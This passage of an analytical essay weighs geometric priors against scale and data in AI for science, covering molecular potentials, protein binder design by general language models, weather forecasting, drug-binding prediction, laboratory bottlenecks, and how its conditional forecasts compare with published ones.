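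Built-in rotation symmetry would probably help mainly by making better use of the few labels available, but the shortage of labels is the bigger problem. *AI in 2030* cites a 2024 benchmark on which models that predicted small-molecule binding struggled to beat chance. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its IsoDDE system predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods, in a fraction of the time. The company also reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the benchmark structures least like the training data. The system is proprietary, so outside researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from its architecture and how much from data or compute.

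Catalysis is easier in that DFT can calculate how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface, and Passaro and Zitnick had two million structures of molecules on surfaces to train on. But it takes experiments to find out whether a catalyst keeps working for months in a reactor. AI should therefore speed up the search for candidate catalysts well before it shortens the testing.

### Conditional forecasts

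If computers can generate the training labels, more compute allows both more data and larger models. Models of molecules and materials should then keep improving whether equivariant or unconstrained networks perform better, because both kinds are already near the top of the rankings. This forecast would be wrong if the errors of all the leading potentials stopped falling while datasets and budgets kept growing. Kavanagh and colleagues found a mild sign of this, as their predictions of crystal stability hardly improved with ten times as many structures. The forecast would also be wrong if unconstrained models fell steadily further behind at equal compute, because progress would then depend on the network's design.

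As potentials improve, the errors of DFT itself will eventually limit their accuracy. Going further requires coupled-cluster labels, which take far more computing to produce, so data-efficient designs would regain some of their value.

Geometric priors, pretraining and self-distillation should stay useful for longer where labels come from experiments, as with protein complexes and binding strengths. A plain transformer that trained only on experimental structures and matched Pairmixer on antibodies would be strong evidence against this. SimpleFold isn't such evidence, because it learned mostly from other models' predictions. The forecast is mainly about priors such as triangle multiplication. Building in rotation symmetry matters less, because a diffusion module can learn it with little extra compute. A clear win for an equivariant diffusion module over an unconstrained one, trained on the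 same data with the same compute, would refute that part.

Weather models trained only on ERA5 should level off in accuracy, so further gains should come mostly from new observations, simulated weather and better training methods. *AI in 2030* also identifies data as the main obstacle, because many of the proposed new sources are not collected systematically and some arrive too late for live forecasts. This prediction would be wrong if networks well above 1.24 billion parameters kept reducing their error on unseen weather without new data.

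Progress on drug binding should track the number and variety of measurements. That would change if a model trained almost entirely on simulated binding energies could rank compounds for an unfamiliar protein as well as a laboratory test does. Compute could then supply most of the training labels, and the forecast for molecules and materials would apply to drug binding too.

### General language models as protein designers

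A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of the unconstrained approach, because it has no built-in geometry and most of its training text has nothing to do with molecules. If such a model could replace specialised protein models, that would be strong evidence that Sutton's lesson holds in science.

A 2025 preprint, *General-Purpose Large Language Models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Have Evolved Protein Design*, tested an open model with no biology-specific training on two protein-design problems. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a much larger effort with laboratory tests. The models reason in words and write ordinary code to produce protein shapes and sequences. Code can rotate coordinates exactly, so a model that has learned geometry from text doesn't need to learn it from rotated copies of structures.

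The protein company Onava ran two rounds of experiments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that GPT-6.2 first designed small proteins to bind to five targets, working from the targets' three-dimensional structures. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. In *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, the Japanese site oaoage (2026) lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA.

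In the second round the models rewrote parts of antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 (70%) bound their targets. Of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher, presumably because the models started from proteins that already bind.

Specialised models have done better at designing new binders. RFdiffusion, a diffusion model with rotation symmetry built in, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. Biohub reports 36–88% for small binders designed with ESMFold2, depending on the target. The groups used different targets and ways of choosing candidates, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

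An unreleased OpenAI research model did better than RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given fragment. It succeeded on 43.7% of designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, an earlier model trained mostly on protein data, it said that computer-only evaluations of protein models are often of limited value, so these scores deserve caution.

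OpenAI states limitations that bear on the question of priors. The experiments did not show end-to-end design, because specialised structure predictors screened the candidates. The models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised some benchmark answers. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which must be specific, stable, active and safe.

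The general model therefore still relied on networks that had learned from experimental structures. Even so, it produced binders for all five targets, which is remarkable for a system without a protein-specific design. If a later version matched ESMFold2 on the same targets without specialised tools, that would be strong evidence against the forecast that priors will stay useful for proteins.

### Laboratories, data access and adoption

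Many researchers think that architecture is a minor factor, because laboratory work limits science more than neural networks do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as hypotheses become very easy to generate, the scarce resource is the means to test them. Unless science changes how it allocates that resource, they write, AI will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational methods. Testing a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season.

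Access to data is another limit. Companies keep many experimental results private, including failures, so an AI system that uses only public data may propose experiments that a company has already tried and abandoned.

Steps that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster a project can finish. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that the most advanced AI could speed up mental tasks such as designing experiments about 100-fold, and physical tasks about 25-fold with the help of robots. A project that spends half its time on each would then finish 40 times faster. But if a tenth of the time goes on waiting that nobody can shorten, such as watching for side effects, and the rest splits evenly, the project would finish only about 8 times faster, and could never finish more than 10 times faster however fast the AI was.

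Architecture affects how much data and simulation a field needs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's data exponents allow a rough estimate of the difference. To halve the part of the error that comes from limited data, eSEN, with an exponent of 0.75, needs 2.5 times as many labels, while the unconstrained network, with an exponent of 0.31, needs 9.4 times as many. Starting from OMol25's 100 million DFT calculations, eSEN would need about 150 million new calculations and the unconstrained network about 840 million. At 60 compute hours each, that is about 9 billion hours for eSEN and 50 billion for the unconstrained network.

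These figures overstate the advantage, because current unconstrained potentials are much better than the one in that study. They also apply to molecular forces, and nobody has measured such exponents for a quantity like binding strength. In principle, though, needing fewer labels helps most where each label requires an experiment.

Better predictions can also help in slow stages that they can't shorten, such as clinical trials. *AI in 2030* puts the failure rate of drugs at about 50% in each of three trial phases, so about one in eight passes all three. If better candidates raised the success rate in each phase to 60%, more than one in five would pass. This would require predicting how a drug works in patients, which is much harder than predicting how tightly it binds to its target.

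Weather forecasting avoids most of these problems. A forecast needs no new experiment, and forecasters can check it against observations within days. This is a large part of why forecasting centres adopted AI models so quickly.

### Comparison with published forecasts

Other forecasts mostly agree on the order in which AI may speed up the sciences, but for different reasons. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI expects the largest gains in software and mathematics, where models can train and check their work entirely on a computer. In molecular biology, it expects AI to solve current tests of how small molecules bind within a few years, but to take longer to predict interactions between arbitrary proteins. Because trials and approval typically take eight years, it expects few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools available when the report was written.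 It expects weather forecasting to keep improving, especially for rare events, with data as the main constraint.

Tomašev and colleagues predict "highly jagged" progress, with fields that can verify results by computer moving ahead of the rest. They stress how easily results can be checked more than the supply of labels. Easy checking and plentiful labels often go together, since a simulator that can check a prediction can also produce training labels. Weather forecasting is an exception, because checking takes almost no effort but the record of past weather is fixed.

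Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and older methods in 27 disciplines, from papers published between 2000 and early 2025. AI was both more accurate and used less computing in 38.3% of the comparisons in Earth and space sciences, 21.7% in physical modelling and 8.0% in life sciences. When AI replaced scientific computing methods, such as physics simulations, it needed about 600 times less computing on average. When it replaced ordinary statistics, it was usually more accurate but needed about ten times as much computing.

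This partly supports the emphasis on computable labels, because a field with good simulators has both a source of labels and a slow method for AI to replace. But one of the four questions, the one about labels, favours molecules and materials, and AI did much better in Earth sciences than in physical modelling. The two fields had almost the same mix of older methods. One possible reason for the gap is that the sample ends before most potentials trained on 100 million structures appeared. Another is that physical modelling covers many problems besides atoms.

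Epoch AI's forecasts have proved too cautious in mathematics. It expected AI to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by 2030, but by September 2026 Tomašev and colleagues had cited an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Forecasts based on steady trends may therefore underestimate progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. The same models can't shorten an eight-year drug approval, so the gap between the fastest and slowest sciences may grow wider than these forecasts suggest.
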